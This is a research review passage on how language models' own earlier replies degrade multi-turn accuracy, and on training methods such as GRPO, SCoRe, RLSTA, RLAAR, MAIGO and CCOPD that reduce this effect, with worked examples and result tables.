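*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) tracks several parts of one task separately over 400 steps. Each message gives Qwen3-8B, running without reasoning, a record with a four-character code, two numbers and a random token. The model answers with a count of the records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and a copy of the token. If it has seen the code before, it must report a duplicate instead. Its answers stay in the context.

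Without intervention, the model kept the correct count in all 20 runs of 400 steps. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs on each of two machines. A list of the codes already seen, which was meant to help, also made the count go wrong in every run. The blocks had no clear effect on the sums and codes.

Those blocks were in the user's messages, so they show how fragile the count is but don't test self-conditioning. In a follow-up that does, Serval raised the count in one of the model's own past answers to 10 above the true value at some point after step 100, and changed nothing else. In all 20 runs the model continued from the false number, and its count was still 10 too high about 16 to 20 steps later. When every later message also stated the last correct count, all 20 runs returned to the true value within two steps.

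Serval's result agrees with Sinha and colleagues' finding that a model will build on a wrong value in its own history, but the failure is different. If the true count is 101 and the history contains 111, a model that continues with 112 and 113 has kept an old mistake without making a new one, and the turn-by-turn scoring of the running-sum task would mark both answers correct. The model was also following Serval's instructions, since the task requires carrying the count forward. In the running-sum experiment, old mistakes made new ones more likely, and Serval's result is not evidence for or against that effect.

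The two studies differ on how well models perform when their earlier replies are left unedited. These findings don't conflict, because the running sum requires a lookup and an addition at every turn, while the count only requires adding one to the last number.

Serval also tested the reminder under continued disruption. With irrelevant text before every record, the model lost count in 15 of 20 runs over 200 steps. Adding the correct count before each message reduced this to zero, while adding neutral text of the same length left 19 runs with errors. The added length therefore did not cause the improvement, which fits the filler result of Li and colleagues.

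A single reminder, given just after the first error, was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, five never returned to the correct count. Eight stayed correct for at least five steps, but four of those went wrong again later. The samples are small, but they suggest that one correction often does not outweigh a long series of the model's own wrong answers. The reminders also came from a program that knew the true count, so they have the same limitation as the corrected histories in the running-sum task.

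### Fixed users, foreign text and accuracy tasks

In the counting and running-sum tasks, the user's messages are fixed in advance, so it doesn't matter that nobody reacts to the edited replies. It does matter in an ordinary conversation, where a person who received "Acknowledged." five times in a row would complain or start again, and a person who received a good clarifying question would answer it. Li and colleagues say that their effects hold only for the recorded messages. Their method allows a clean comparison because it leaves out how the model's replies affect the user, but that influence could account for much of the drift in conversations about beliefs or feelings.

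In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users with conditions such as depression, psychosis or mania, while another model rated each chatbot reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). They took the first reply in a conversation that scored at least 7 and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a safer version. Then they continued the conversation from both versions, and the simulated user could respond differently to each.

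The chatbot's next reply was less concerning after the safer version. Over the next five replies, the two branches differed by about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale, and the difference did not clearly shrink. This is some of the best evidence that one reply can affect a model's later conduct as well as its accuracy. But the effect is modest, and part of it may come from the user, who was now answering a calmer message. The experiment also replaced a bad reply with a good one, so it doesn't show what deleting the bad reply would have done.

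Models may also detect that edited replies are not their own. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that chat models are three to four times less uncertain about the next token when continuing their own text than when reading other text. In a control that kept the model and chat format the same, replacing the model's replies with another model's almost completely changed its internal representations of its uncertainty. The paper concludes that a model behaves differently after inserted text than it does naturally. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, identified 9 to 35% of inserted answers that went against its preferences, and that models often returned to their usual answer without flagging anything.

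Replacing a model's replies with text it didn't write could bias the results in either direction. If the model is less influenced by such text, artificial mistakes will do less harm than real ones, and the experiments will understate self-conditioning. A series of identical "Acknowledged." replies might be unfamiliar to the model and lower its score, which would hide some of the benefit of removing bad replies. The running-sum task is probably the least affected, because each reply is just a number between two tags, with no style to distinguish the model's own replies from edited ones.

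Replies that contain written reasoning are harder to edit convincingly. Sinha and colleagues considered changing only the final number, but the answer would then contradict the reasoning above it, and the model might learn to rely less on its own reasoning. When they removed the old reasoning altogether, models that had only been told to think step by step stopped doing so. The researchers eventually used a program to generate flawed reasoning, and accuracy still fell as errors increased. They kept this result out of their main analysis because the edits introduced too many other differences.

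It is unclear how far these results carry over to less artificial tasks. Sinha and colleagues read through annotated failures of AI agents on more realistic benchmarks and judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) resembled self-conditioning. They based these judgements on finished runs and did not test them by editing the agents' earlier replies.

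The corresponding experiment on a model's persona has mostly not been done. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured persona drift in 23 models after a long coding session and used a filler control to separate the effect of the session's content from that of its length. But most of the models read a session written by another model, so the study did not test whether their own earlier replies would make them drift.

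## Reinforcement learning on multi-turn conversations with task rewards

Reinforcement learning on conversations, with a reward for a correct final answer, changes only the model's weights, whereas the editing experiments changed only its context. Huang and colleagues suggest this training as a future remedy for context pollution, and several other groups have tried it.

A higher SHARDED score after such training could have several explanations. The model may have learned to avoid the early wrong reply, for example by asking how fast Jay makes snowballs instead of guessing "three hours". It may have learned to resist the wrong reply, and to answer "five hours" with "three hours" still in the context. It may also just have become better at mathematics. Only resisting the wrong reply lowers the model's dependence on its history, so final accuracy alone can't show that this dependence fell.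 All the studies below measure performance on tasks such as mathematics, code and simple games, and training a model's persona or values requires other rewards.

### One GRPO step on a conversation

Most of these studies use GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. Suppose the snowball conversation has reached its last turn. The context contains the model's earlier answer of three hours, and the user has just mentioned the melting. GRPO samples a group of replies to this one context, here four. One says five hours and the others repeat "three hours", so an automatic check gives them rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. With $R_i$ for the reward of reply $i$ and $G$ for the size of the group, the advantage of each reply is

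$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the right reply has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong reply has an advantage of −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token of the right reply in this context and lowers that of every token of the wrong replies, in proportion to these advantages. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move a token's probability, and a KL penalty usually keeps the model close to its starting point.

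If all four replies say "three hours", every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the step carries no information about the task. GRPO therefore works only if the model sometimes gives something other than its old answer by chance. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models usually can. Accuracy on a single attempt was more than 20% lower when users revealed information gradually than when they gave everything in one message. When one success in eight attempts was enough, the drop was under 7%.

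In this example the history is fixed and training acts only on the last reply, so the model practises resisting an earlier wrong reply but gets no direct practice in avoiding one. The alternative is to sample whole conversations and assign each conversation's advantage to every token the model wrote in it. The model can then also learn to avoid early guesses, although training will reinforce a guess whenever the conversation happens to end well.

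### Early work on self-correction

Rewarding a model for correct final answers does not necessarily teach it to correct its wrong ones. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve mathematics problems. Whether its answer was right or wrong, they then told it that there might be an error in its solution and asked it to try again. Before any training in self-correction, accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second, mainly because the model changed correct answers to incorrect ones.

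Ordinary multi-turn reinforcement learning improved both the first and second attempts but did not increase the improvement from one to the other, because the model learned to keep its first answer. The researchers point out that this strategy can earn as much reward on the training problems as real correction. If the first answer is already the best the model can give, changing it cannot earn more reward.

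The SCoRe method makes that strategy less attractive. Its first stage rewards only the second answer, while a penalty keeps the first answers close to the original model's, mistakes included. The second stage trains both answers and adds a bonus proportional to the second reward minus the first. After training, accuracy rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second. The second attempt now helped mainly because the model changed a right answer to a wrong one on only 1.4% of problems, down from 15.8% before training. It corrected a wrong answer on 5.8% of problems, up from 4.6%. It also had fewer wrong first answers to correct, so the share of them it corrected rose from about 10% to 14.5%.

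A coding test from the same study supports the theoretical case for on-policy data. A model trained with SFT on pairs of wrong and right programs repaired another model's programs almost as well as one trained with SCoRe (59.8% against 60.6%). But when each model revised its own first attempt, the SFT model lost 1.8 points and the SCoRe model gained 12.2. The study measures how a model treats its own earlier reply, though only over two attempts and after the model is explicitly asked to look for errors.

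Reinforcement learning on single questions may make models more repetitive. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) answered each wrong solution with a message such as "try again". When a model trained on single questions failed five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer each time in nearly 70% of cases. They also compared published models before and after various kinds of reinforcement learning. The share of distinct answers fell in every case, including from 38.0% to 15.4% in one model with 1.5 billion parameters. Training with the "try again" messages raised success over several turns by up to 14% compared with single-turn training.

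The study measures repetition, but a model can repeat an answer without copying it from its history, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on a few answers. If a model couldn't see its earlier attempts but gave one particular wrong answer with 93% probability each time, five attempts would all match about 70% of the time. Liu, Wang and colleagues make the same argument in general form, proving that a lower-entropy (more predictable) model must repeat itself more. Copying would be an additional cause of repetition, and the test doesn't separate the two causes.

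### RLSTA: training the last reply against a bad history

Chen and colleagues tried to train models to resist a bad history, especially to drop earlier reasoning that the user has invalidated. In some of their conversations, the user adds information piece by piece, as in SHARDED. In others, the first message states the whole problem with some wrong values, and the user corrects them one at a time. In the second kind, a model can't avoid an early wrong answer by waiting for more information, because the problem already seems complete.

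To find out where multi-turn errors come from, they first collected conversations that ended in a wrong answer, on problems that the model solved more than 70% of the time when given in one message. They then had GPT-4o assign each failure a cause. GPT-4o attributed 70 to 90% of the failures to earlier replies that were either wrong or technically correct but misleading. The rest were new mistakes in the last turn. The share attributed to earlier replies was also above 70% for GPT-5-mini and the reasoning model o3.

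The percentage probably overstates causation. GPT-4o read finished transcripts, and when the same error appears in an earlier reply and in the last one, a reader will naturally blame the earlier reply, even if the model would have made the mistake anyway. The neutralization experiment, which used other models and tasks, fixed at most about half of the failures on pass-or-fail tasks.

GPT-4o also rated how closely the reasoning in the untrained models' last reply followed the reply before it. The ratings were high, but that alone means little, since two consecutive replies about one problem will naturally resemble each other. The more useful finding is that the models followed the history about equally closely whether it led to a right or a wrong answer.

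The training method, RLSTA (reinforcement learning with single-turn anchors), uses the model's better performance on single messages to correct its behaviour in conversations. First, it filters the training data. If $H$ is a conversation history, $x_{\text{full}}$ is all of the user's information in one message, and a checker Ver gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the method keeps $H$ only if

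$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Ver}(m) \mid x_{\text{full}}] > \mathbb{E}[\text{Ver}(m) \mid H]$$

where $m$ is the model's reply. This leaves the cases in which the model can solve the problem but does worse with the conversation in front of it.

GRPO then trains the last reply, with an additional reward. A frozen copy of the original model reads $x_{\text{full}}$, without the assistant history, and computes how probable it finds each token of the new reply. The single-turn anchor reward is the geometric mean of these probabilities over the $L$ tokens of the reply:

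$$R_s = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{L} \pi_{\text{ref}}(m_k \mid x_{\text{full}}, m_{<k})\right)^{1/L}$$

A sentence that makes sense only because of an earlier mistake tends to lower $R_s$. In one test conversation, a user asked what John's physical therapy cost, and the model invented an insurance policy that paid 80%. When the user later gave the price of $125 an hour, the untrained model still applied the insurance and answered $600. After RLSTA, the model gave the correct total of $3,000 from the same history. The frozen copy would probably have assigned a low probability to any mention of insurance, because no user message contained one.

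The total reward is $R = R_v + R_s/G$, where $R_v$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Since the anchor reward $R_s$ is never more than 1, a wrong reply can't outscore a right one. The anchor matters most when every reply in the group is wrong. Suppose four wrong replies have anchor rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Plain GRPO would give them all zero advantage. With the anchor, the first gets +1.73 and the others −0.58, the same as if only the first reply had been right, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges small differences. Training therefore strongly reinforces a wrong answer for resembling the model's single-turn reasoning. This is tolerable only because the filter selects problems on which that reasoning is better than what the conversation produces.

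The training set had only 500 or 600 histories per model, all about school mathematics. The table gives accuracy averaged over three tests: mathematics with added information, code with added information, and mathematics with corrected information.

| Model | Untrained | SFT | Plain GRPO | RLSTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | .439 | .427 | .520 | .572 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | .540 | .581 | .659 | .676 |
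| Qwen3-4B | .652 | .693 | .731 | .784 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | .398 | .421 | .473 | .498 |

Plain GRPO, which rewards only the right answer, produced most of the total gain (60% to 88%). On corrected information, it did slightly better than RLSTA for Qwen2.5-7B (.836 against .822). The SFT models, which were trained to give a correct single-turn answer after the same kind of history, gained much less. With RLSTA, accuracy on single messages hardly changed, with relative differences between −0.9% and +3.3%, so better mathematical ability does not explain its results.

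The anchor contributed more to the transfer from mathematics to code. RLSTA raised code scores for all four models, by .036, .038, .182 and .065 in the order of the table. These gains were modest except for Qwen3-4B's. Plain GRPO lowered the first model's score by .030 and raised the others by less than RLSTA did. The benefits of training on the two basic kinds of conversation also carried over to mixtures of them. In conversations where a user gave a series of wrong facts and then corrected them all, Qwen3-4B's score rose from .574 to .858.

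Chen and colleagues also trained with the anchor reward alone and report results comparable to full RLSTA. They present this as training without an external verifier, which would be useful for conversations that have no answer key, but the filter had already used a verifier to choose the histories. When they removed the filter as well, accuracy was lower, but about the same as plain GRPO on the same unfiltered data. This second result better indicates how the method could perform where answers can't be checked, though so far it covers only mathematics.

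Unlike most of this literature, the study measured sensitivity to history as well as accuracy. After training, the model's last reply still closely followed histories that had led the untrained model to a right answer, but it followed those that had led to a wrong answer much less. Some of this difference is a by-product of accuracy, since a model has to depart from an earlier wrong answer to give a right one. But the pattern suggests that the model learned to distinguish between histories rather than ignore them all.

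RLSTA is only partly on-policy. The model being trained samples the last reply, but in the main experiments Qwen2.5-3B generated the raw histories for all four models. In a direct comparison, Qwen2.5-3B averaged .572 after training on its own histories and .553 after training on Llama's, while Llama scored about .50 with either. For this purpose, having plausible mistakes in the history seems to matter more than whether the model made them.

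The test conversations mostly followed a fixed script. In a version with a simulated user who chose what to reveal next, RLSTA raised Llama 3.1 8B from .443 to .654 on mathematics and from .223 to .309 on code. The trained model wrote all the replies in this version, so some of the gain may have come from better early replies. The mathematics conversations took about 17% more tokens. RLSTA can't help with problems that the model fails even when they are stated in a single message.

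### Rewarding the model for waiting

*Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains models mainly to avoid guessing too early. Its method, RLAAR, samples whole conversations. In 10% of the multi-turn training conversations, the user stops before giving all the facts, and the model earns a reward only by abstaining. The model cannot predict whether another message will come, so the best policy is to judge at every turn whether the problem is solvable yet.

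Early in training, a weak model rarely reaches a right answer in a long conversation, so it rarely gets a reward. RLAAR therefore begins with complete problems and records the average reward. It then moves to two-message conversations and adds another message each time the model reaches 80% of that initial average, up to five messages. On Qwen3-1.7B, this curriculum gave a SHARDED score that was 71.9% of the CONCAT score, compared with 63.2% when training mixed all lengths from the start. With a 60% threshold, the model advanced too quickly and ended at 40.9%, below the 58.8% it had before training. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, also found a curriculum necessary for chains of dependent mathematics problems in a single prompt. Training on single problems hardly helped with longer chains.

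For Qwen3-8B, RLAAR raised the ratio of SHARDED to CONCAT accuracy from 62.6% to 75.1%, averaged over mathematics, code, database queries and tool calls. SHARDED accuracy improved on all four tasks, by between 4 and 17 points, so the ratio did not rise only because CONCAT accuracy fell. The training had covered only mathematics and code. The model also abstained on 73.4% of unsolvable conversations, up from 33.5%. SFT on replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro raised abstention to 49.0% but left the accuracy ratio unchanged.

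An ablation with Qwen3-1.7B gives the best available hint about the relative value of avoiding wrong replies and resisting their influence. Training on whole conversations with a reward for accuracy alone raised the ratio from 58.8% to 64.3%, while abstention fell from 23.0% to 17.4%. The model did better despite guessing more often, so it had either learned to cope with its guesses or become better at the tasks. Adding the abstention reward raised the ratio to 71.9%, so more than half of the total gain depended on teaching the model to wait. Too much of this reward is harmful. When half of the conversations were unsolvable, the model abstained so often that the ratio dropped to 27.4%. The study measured final accuracy and abstention, but not what the trained model does with a wrong reply already in its context.

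Chen and colleagues compared RLSTA with the published RLAAR results on Qwen2.5-7B. The untrained model's ratio was .546, compared with .764 for RLAAR and .744 for RLSTA. Telling the RLSTA model in its system prompt to abstain when necessary raised its ratio to .773. Adding this instruction helped surprisingly little, perhaps because many of the conversations that can be rescued by avoiding a wrong reply can also be rescued by resisting it. Prompting is also a weaker way to teach abstention than training.

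Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *ICPO*, take avoidance further and don't train on multi-turn conversations at all. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, removes one or two conditions from a mathematics problem to make it unsolvable. The model being trained then earns a reward if DeepSeek-V3 classifies its reply as a clarification, a question, a discussion, a hedge or a refusal. On complete problems, it earns the usual reward for a right answer. Since the model never sees its own earlier replies in training, any benefit specific to conversation probably comes from making fewer early guesses.

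| Multi-turn accuracy | Untrained | Standard GRPO | ICPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.0% | 26.1% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.4% | 47.2% | 55.4% |

ICPO improved on standard GRPO by 26% and 17%, or about 22% on average. This is a substantial effect, and better mathematical ability doesn't explain it, because the two methods scored almost the same on single-message problems. Wang, Mu and colleagues report an average improvement of 75% over standard reinforcement learning, but their figures show that improvement only over the untrained models, where the relative gains are 93% and 57%.

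The same table complicates the researchers' claim that standard reinforcement learning makes models worse in conversation. The training did make models answer ambiguous questions more readily, but their multi-turn accuracy still rose by 9 and 12 points, which the researchers attribute to better mathematical ability. Like the work on RLAAR, the work on ICPO does not show whether the model has become less sensitive to its own mistakes.

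### Copying the commonest action

*LLMs Are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) tested copying separately from whether answers in a conversation are right. Google's Gemma 2 models played a game with ten coloured buttons, each with its own average payout. The prompt listed earlier presses and their payouts, and the model had to choose the next button. A program had chosen the earlier presses at random, and the researchers then repeated the last one between 0 and 100 times.

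The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most common button 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time, but it tended to settle on the best button it had already tried and leave others untested. Larger models in the running-sum experiment still made more mistakes after earlier mistakes, so a model that avoids simple copying can evidently still be prone to other kinds of self-conditioning.

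The researchers then trained the small model by reinforcement learning. It wrote out its reasoning, pressed a button and received the payout as its reward. With up to ten repetitions in the history, the share of choices that copied the most common button fell from 70% to 35%. This direct measurement of sensitivity to history shows that a task reward can weaken copying without specifically targeting it. The share stayed high with many repetitions, however, which is less encouraging for long conversations, where a habit has had time to build up. The histories also came from a random program rather than the model, and they consisted of single words and numbers.

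On-policy training wasn't necessary to play the game well, since SFT on the choices of a standard algorithm for such problems brought the small model's payouts close to that algorithm's. A game with ten buttons suits imitation because a perfect expert takes little compute to run and its examples can cover most situations the model will meet.

### The Echo Trap

Multi-turn reinforcement learning can itself produce repetitive behaviour. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen models on a two-choice gambling task, the puzzle games Sokoban and Frozen Lake, and a simulated shopping site. In the gambling task and Sokoban, performance improved at first and then collapsed. The models reasoned about the gambling task in varied ways early in training, but later repeated the same fixed phrases. They call this the Echo Trap.

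The advantage formula helps explain the collapse. As the replies in a group become more alike, so do their rewards, and the model can learn less from comparing them. In one Frozen Lake run, the spread of rewards dropped sharply at step 40, when average reward was still near its best. Average reward collapsed at about step 90. That run used PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict rewards. PPO usually delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

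Wang, Wang and colleagues got better results by training only on the starting situations whose outcomes varied most. In Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping the most variable 75% delayed collapse from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping 50% avoided it. Their final method keeps 25%, drops the KL penalty and loosens the clipping limit on probability increases. Training on the shopping task didn't collapse even without these changes, possibly because the model was already fairly good at it.

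The Echo Trap is a different problem from self-conditioning, despite its name. It occurred even in the gambling task, which has only one turn, so the model had no earlier replies to echo. The repetition developed during training and across separate games. The study tracked success, rewards and output variety, but didn't test whether the models relied more on their own earlier replies within a game.

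A follow-up, *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), describes a collapse that is harder to notice. The models' reasoning varied between attempts at the same problem but was interchangeable between problems. Entropy, the usual measure of variety, did not reveal this. To detect the collapse, the researchers computed which problem in the batch made each piece of reasoning most probable. With 64 problems, reasoning that ignores the problem would match the right one only 1.6% of the time. Scores based on this matching had a correlation of up to .39 with final performance, whereas entropy's correlation was slightly negative.

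Training could make a model less dependent on its history by making it pay less attention to the whole context, including what the user has just said. The RLSTA results are some evidence that this did not happen with that method, because the trained models still followed good histories and used the user's corrections. ICPO's evidence for flexible behaviour includes its higher entropy, but in the RAGEN-2 experiments entropy was a poor guide to whether reasoning responded to the input.

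## On-policy distillation from a cleaned history

On-policy distillation gives more detailed guidance than a single reward, but a teacher that reads the same flawed history as the student may make the same mistake. Several studies from 2026 address this by giving two copies of one model different contexts. The student copy reads its own flawed history before replying. The teacher copy reads a clean version of the task, without the model's earlier replies, and scores every token the student wrote, as the frozen copy in RLSTA does. Training then moves the student's probabilities for each token towards the teacher's, instead of combining the scores into one reward.

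The method doesn't need a stronger teacher, because the model can often already solve the FULL version of the task. The main studies measured accuracy on tasks such as mathematics, tool calls and household chores in a text game, but did not measure persona or values.

### One training step

Suppose the student's context contains its early answer of three hours to the snowball problem, and the user has just mentioned the melting. The student has written "Jay will be ready in" and is about to choose the next word. The teacher reads the whole problem in one message, followed by the same unfinished sentence. With invented probabilities for the only three plausible words, one step looks like this:

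| Next word | Student before | Teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| three | 80% | 5% | 57% |
| five | 15% | 90% | 36% |
| four | 5% | 5% | 8% |

The reverse KL divergence between the two copies is

$$D = 0.80\ln\frac{0.80}{0.05} + 0.15\ln\frac{0.15}{0.90} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.05} \approx 1.95$$

A model gives each word a raw score before converting the scores to probabilities. The slope of $D$ with respect to the score of word $v$ is

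$$p_S(v)\left[\ln\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)} - D\right]$$

which is 0.66 for "three", −0.56 for "five" and −0.10 for "four". Training moves each score in the direction that lowers $D$. With a step size of 1, this produces the last column, and $D$ falls to 1.07. In practice the steps are much smaller, they change weights that affect every word, and the calculation covers every token of the reply.

Unlike in GRPO, the student learns about "five" here even if it only ever writes "three", because the calculation compares probabilities for the whole vocabulary. But the push on a word's score depends on the student's own probability for that word. If "five" had started at 0.1%, with the difference going to "three", the push on the score for "five" would have been about 0.01 instead of 0.56.

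The teacher's context is also only partly clean, because it includes the student's reply so far. If that reply begins with "As I calculated, three hours", those words are in the teacher's context when it scores the next ones.

### MAIGO

In MAIGO, the method of Zheng and colleagues, the clean version depends on the stage of the conversation. For replies before the last turn, the teacher receives only the user's messages so far. If it also received the FULL problem, it would favour "five hours" before the user had mentioned the melting, and the student would learn to guess. For the last reply, the teacher receives all the user's messages, followed by the complete problem in a standard format, but no solution.

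The teacher starts as a copy of the student and moves 1% of the way towards the student's current weights after every update. The training loss is reverse KL on the last reply and the Jensen–Shannon divergence on earlier replies. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric because it compares the teacher's and the student's probabilities with the average of the two.

Earlier replies also get a reliability weight. If $\delta$ is the average gap between the two copies' log-probabilities for the tokens of a reply, and $m$ is the median gap in the conversation up to that point, the weight is

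$$w = \frac{m}{m+\delta}$$

A typical reply gets a weight of one half, and a reply with three times the median gap gets a quarter. Zheng and colleagues give the second reply less weight, even though the history has presumably distorted it more, because they reason that the clean teacher's signal is less reliable when a conversation has already gone far off course.

Finally, one step in five is a preservation step, in which the student and teacher both read a FULL prompt. This helps the student keep its ability to answer single messages.

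On Qwen2.5-7B, MAIGO did much better than the other training methods. The averages cover mathematics, tool calls, database queries and Python code.

| Accuracy (%) | FULL average | SHARDED average | SHARDED tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 79.3 | 52.8 | 17.8 |
| SFT | 77.5 | 53.0 | 18.2 |
| GRPO | 79.0 | 55.2 | 21.5 |
| RLSTA | 79.4 | 57.6 | 24.5 |
| MAIGO | 78.6 | 66.1 | 46.8 |

Tool calls account for more than half of MAIGO's average gain. Without them, it gained about 8 points and RLSTA about 4. MAIGO also improved Llama 3.1 8B, raising its SHARDED average from 50.7 to 66.1 and its FULL average from 71.2 to 73.6.

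The comparison probably understates what reinforcement learning can do. Every method was trained for 100 steps, which suits a method that gets a signal from every token. In a similar experiment in *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GRPO took about 400 steps to reach its main range of rewards. The table also reports models trained separately for each task, but separate training doesn't seem essential. A single set of added weights trained on all four tasks reached a SHARDED average of 68.3, although it was trained on four times as many examples as each separate model.

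When MAIGO was trained without the loss on earlier replies, its SHARDED average was 61.6, so training on the last reply, together with the preservation steps, was enough for about two thirds of the improvement. Without the preservation steps, the average was 63.8. When the teacher read only the FULL problem at the last turn, without the user's separate messages, the average was 65.9, almost the same as with the complete method.

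Replacing the reliability weight with a uniform one lowered the average to 62.8. Zheng and colleagues take this as support for the weighting. But the uniform weight was apparently 1, about twice the average reliability weight, so the change may also have made the loss on earlier replies too strong.

Zheng and colleagues' sample conversations suggest that the trained model still guesses early but recovers better. In one, the user asks for the difference between Alice's and Erica's ages, then reveals that Erica is 30, that Beth is 5 years older than Erica, and that Alice is 7 years older than Beth. Both models prematurely answer "5" after the message about Beth. After the last message, the untrained model answers "7", the newest number, and the trained model correctly answers "12".

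### CCOPD and polluted histories

Lin and colleagues' method, CCOPD, is simpler. The teacher is a frozen copy of the original model that reads the FULL prompt, and the reverse-KL loss applies only to the final answer. The student therefore gets no direct training in asking questions or waiting, and can only learn to give a good final answer regardless of what it said earlier.

The main model was Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off, trained on 6,000 school mathematics conversations. Training took about 132 GPU-hours on consumer graphics cards. SHARDED accuracy in mathematics rose from 65.9% to 82.5%, and FULL accuracy stayed at 90.2%. The test had only 103 problems, with ten attempts at each. The 95% interval for the gain is about 7 to 26 points.

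The same model also improved on tasks it had not trained on.

| SHARDED score | Untrained | CCOPD |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 58.0 | 83.7 |
| Database queries | 54.3 | 70.0 |
| Python code | 33.2 | 49.4 |
| Table descriptions | 23.8 | 29.4 |
| Summaries | 13.6 | 14.4 |

The average across these five tasks rose from 36.9 to 49.8, and only the gain on summaries is small enough to be due to chance. However, SFT on worked solutions to the same conversations raised the average to 46.1 without improving SHARDED mathematics. Much of the transfer may therefore come from practice at giving a final answer after a completed conversation, which doesn't require a teacher with a cleaned history. GRPO raised mathematics to 74.8 but slightly lowered the average on the other tasks, to 34.9.

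Gains on other models were less even. Qwen3-4B gained only 1.7 points in mathematics but 15.9 on the other tasks, while Llama 3.1 8B gained 7.0 and 9.3 points, respectively. A bigger teacher did not help Qwen3-8B, which reached only 69.9% in mathematics with Qwen3-14B as the teacher, perhaps because the two models phrase their answers differently. The direction of the KL divergence mattered less, since forward KL still gave 79.0%.

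Lin and colleagues also tested directly whether a bad history still influenced the trained model. They gave each model a complete math problem, followed by a message in which the assistant claimed to have already solved it and gave a wrong number, usually the right answer plus one. The user then asked for the final answer. The untrained model's accuracy fell from 90.2% to 33.0%, while the trained model's fell only to 89.3%. When the wrong number instead appeared in the user's message as a "verified" hint, accuracy was 63.1% before training and 88.3% after.

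This is strong evidence that the trained model is less sensitive to a false claim. Better mathematical ability cannot explain the result, because both models did equally well on clean problems. But a model that ignored every earlier reply would also pass the test. Lin and colleagues therefore had the assistant invent a random number during the conversation and later asked for the right answer plus that number, which appeared only in the assistant's reply. The trained model scored 82.5%, the same as on the original problems, so it could still use its history when the user asked it to. An ordinary conversation is harder, because some earlier replies are useful, others are wrong, and nothing marks which are which.

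Another test compared the model's word probabilities with those it would have had after a FULL prompt. In the untrained model, replacing the earlier replies with neutral text of the same length brought the two sets of probabilities closer together. Lin and colleagues summarize this effect with a slope, which fell from 0.54 to −0.09 after training. The trained model also attended more to the user's facts and less to its own earlier claims, but this is weaker evidence because attention to a reply did not predict whether removing it would help in the Turn Surgery experiments.

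### Deleting the history compared with training

An application could also remove the model's earlier replies if the aim is to answer as though they were absent. Both studies tried this on the untrained model. Zheng and colleagues replayed recorded conversations with the same user messages and no earlier replies, while Lin and colleagues replaced the replies with neutral acknowledgements of equal length.

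| Accuracy (%) | Removing earlier replies | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (Zheng and colleagues) | 60.20 → 78.01 | 63.00 → 79.91 |
| Tool calls (Zheng and colleagues) | 16.75 → 54.45 | 17.8 → 46.8 |
| Database queries (Zheng and colleagues) | 38.18 → 43.22 | 42.2 → 50.0 |
| Python code (Zheng and colleagues) | 74.39 → 79.88 | 80.6 → 85.2 |
| Mathematics (Lin and colleagues) | 65.9 → 80.6 | 65.9 → 82.5 |

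In their replay test, Zheng and colleagues graded the model's output directly. In their main results, another model decided whether a reply was an attempt at an answer and, for some tasks, extracted the answer. The table's two columns are therefore not strictly comparable for tool calls, database queries and code. For mathematics, the table uses a separate test in which they also graded the trained model's output directly. The starting figures still differ slightly, but the gains are nearly the same, at 17.8 points for deletion and 16.9 for training.

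Lin and colleagues make the cleanest comparison because they graded both remedies the same way. Neutral replacement produced almost 90% of the gain that training did, and the remaining difference of 1.9 points is small for a test with 103 problems. On current evidence, this kind of training does about as well as removing the replies.

These tests favor deletion because the user's messages contain everything the task requires. Even so, neutralization lowered Python scores in Li and colleagues' replays, although deletion raised them in Zheng and colleagues' test. The models differed, and Zheng and colleagues used only HumanEval, whose short functions may be easy to rewrite from scratch. In conversations where users refer back to earlier turns, the main reason to prefer training is that a trained model keeps its history and can still look things up in it.

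An application can also have a model rewrite the whole conversation as a single request. Lin and colleagues' untrained model reached 79.6% in mathematics when a second copy of Qwen3-8B did the rewriting, but only 68.0% when the smaller Qwen3-4B did, so a poor rewrite loses most of the benefit. Combining CCOPD with another remedy, a prompt that makes the model restate the user's goal before each reply, lowered accuracy from 82.5% to 79.6%. Lin and colleagues suggest that a wrong restatement becomes one more misleading reply in the history.

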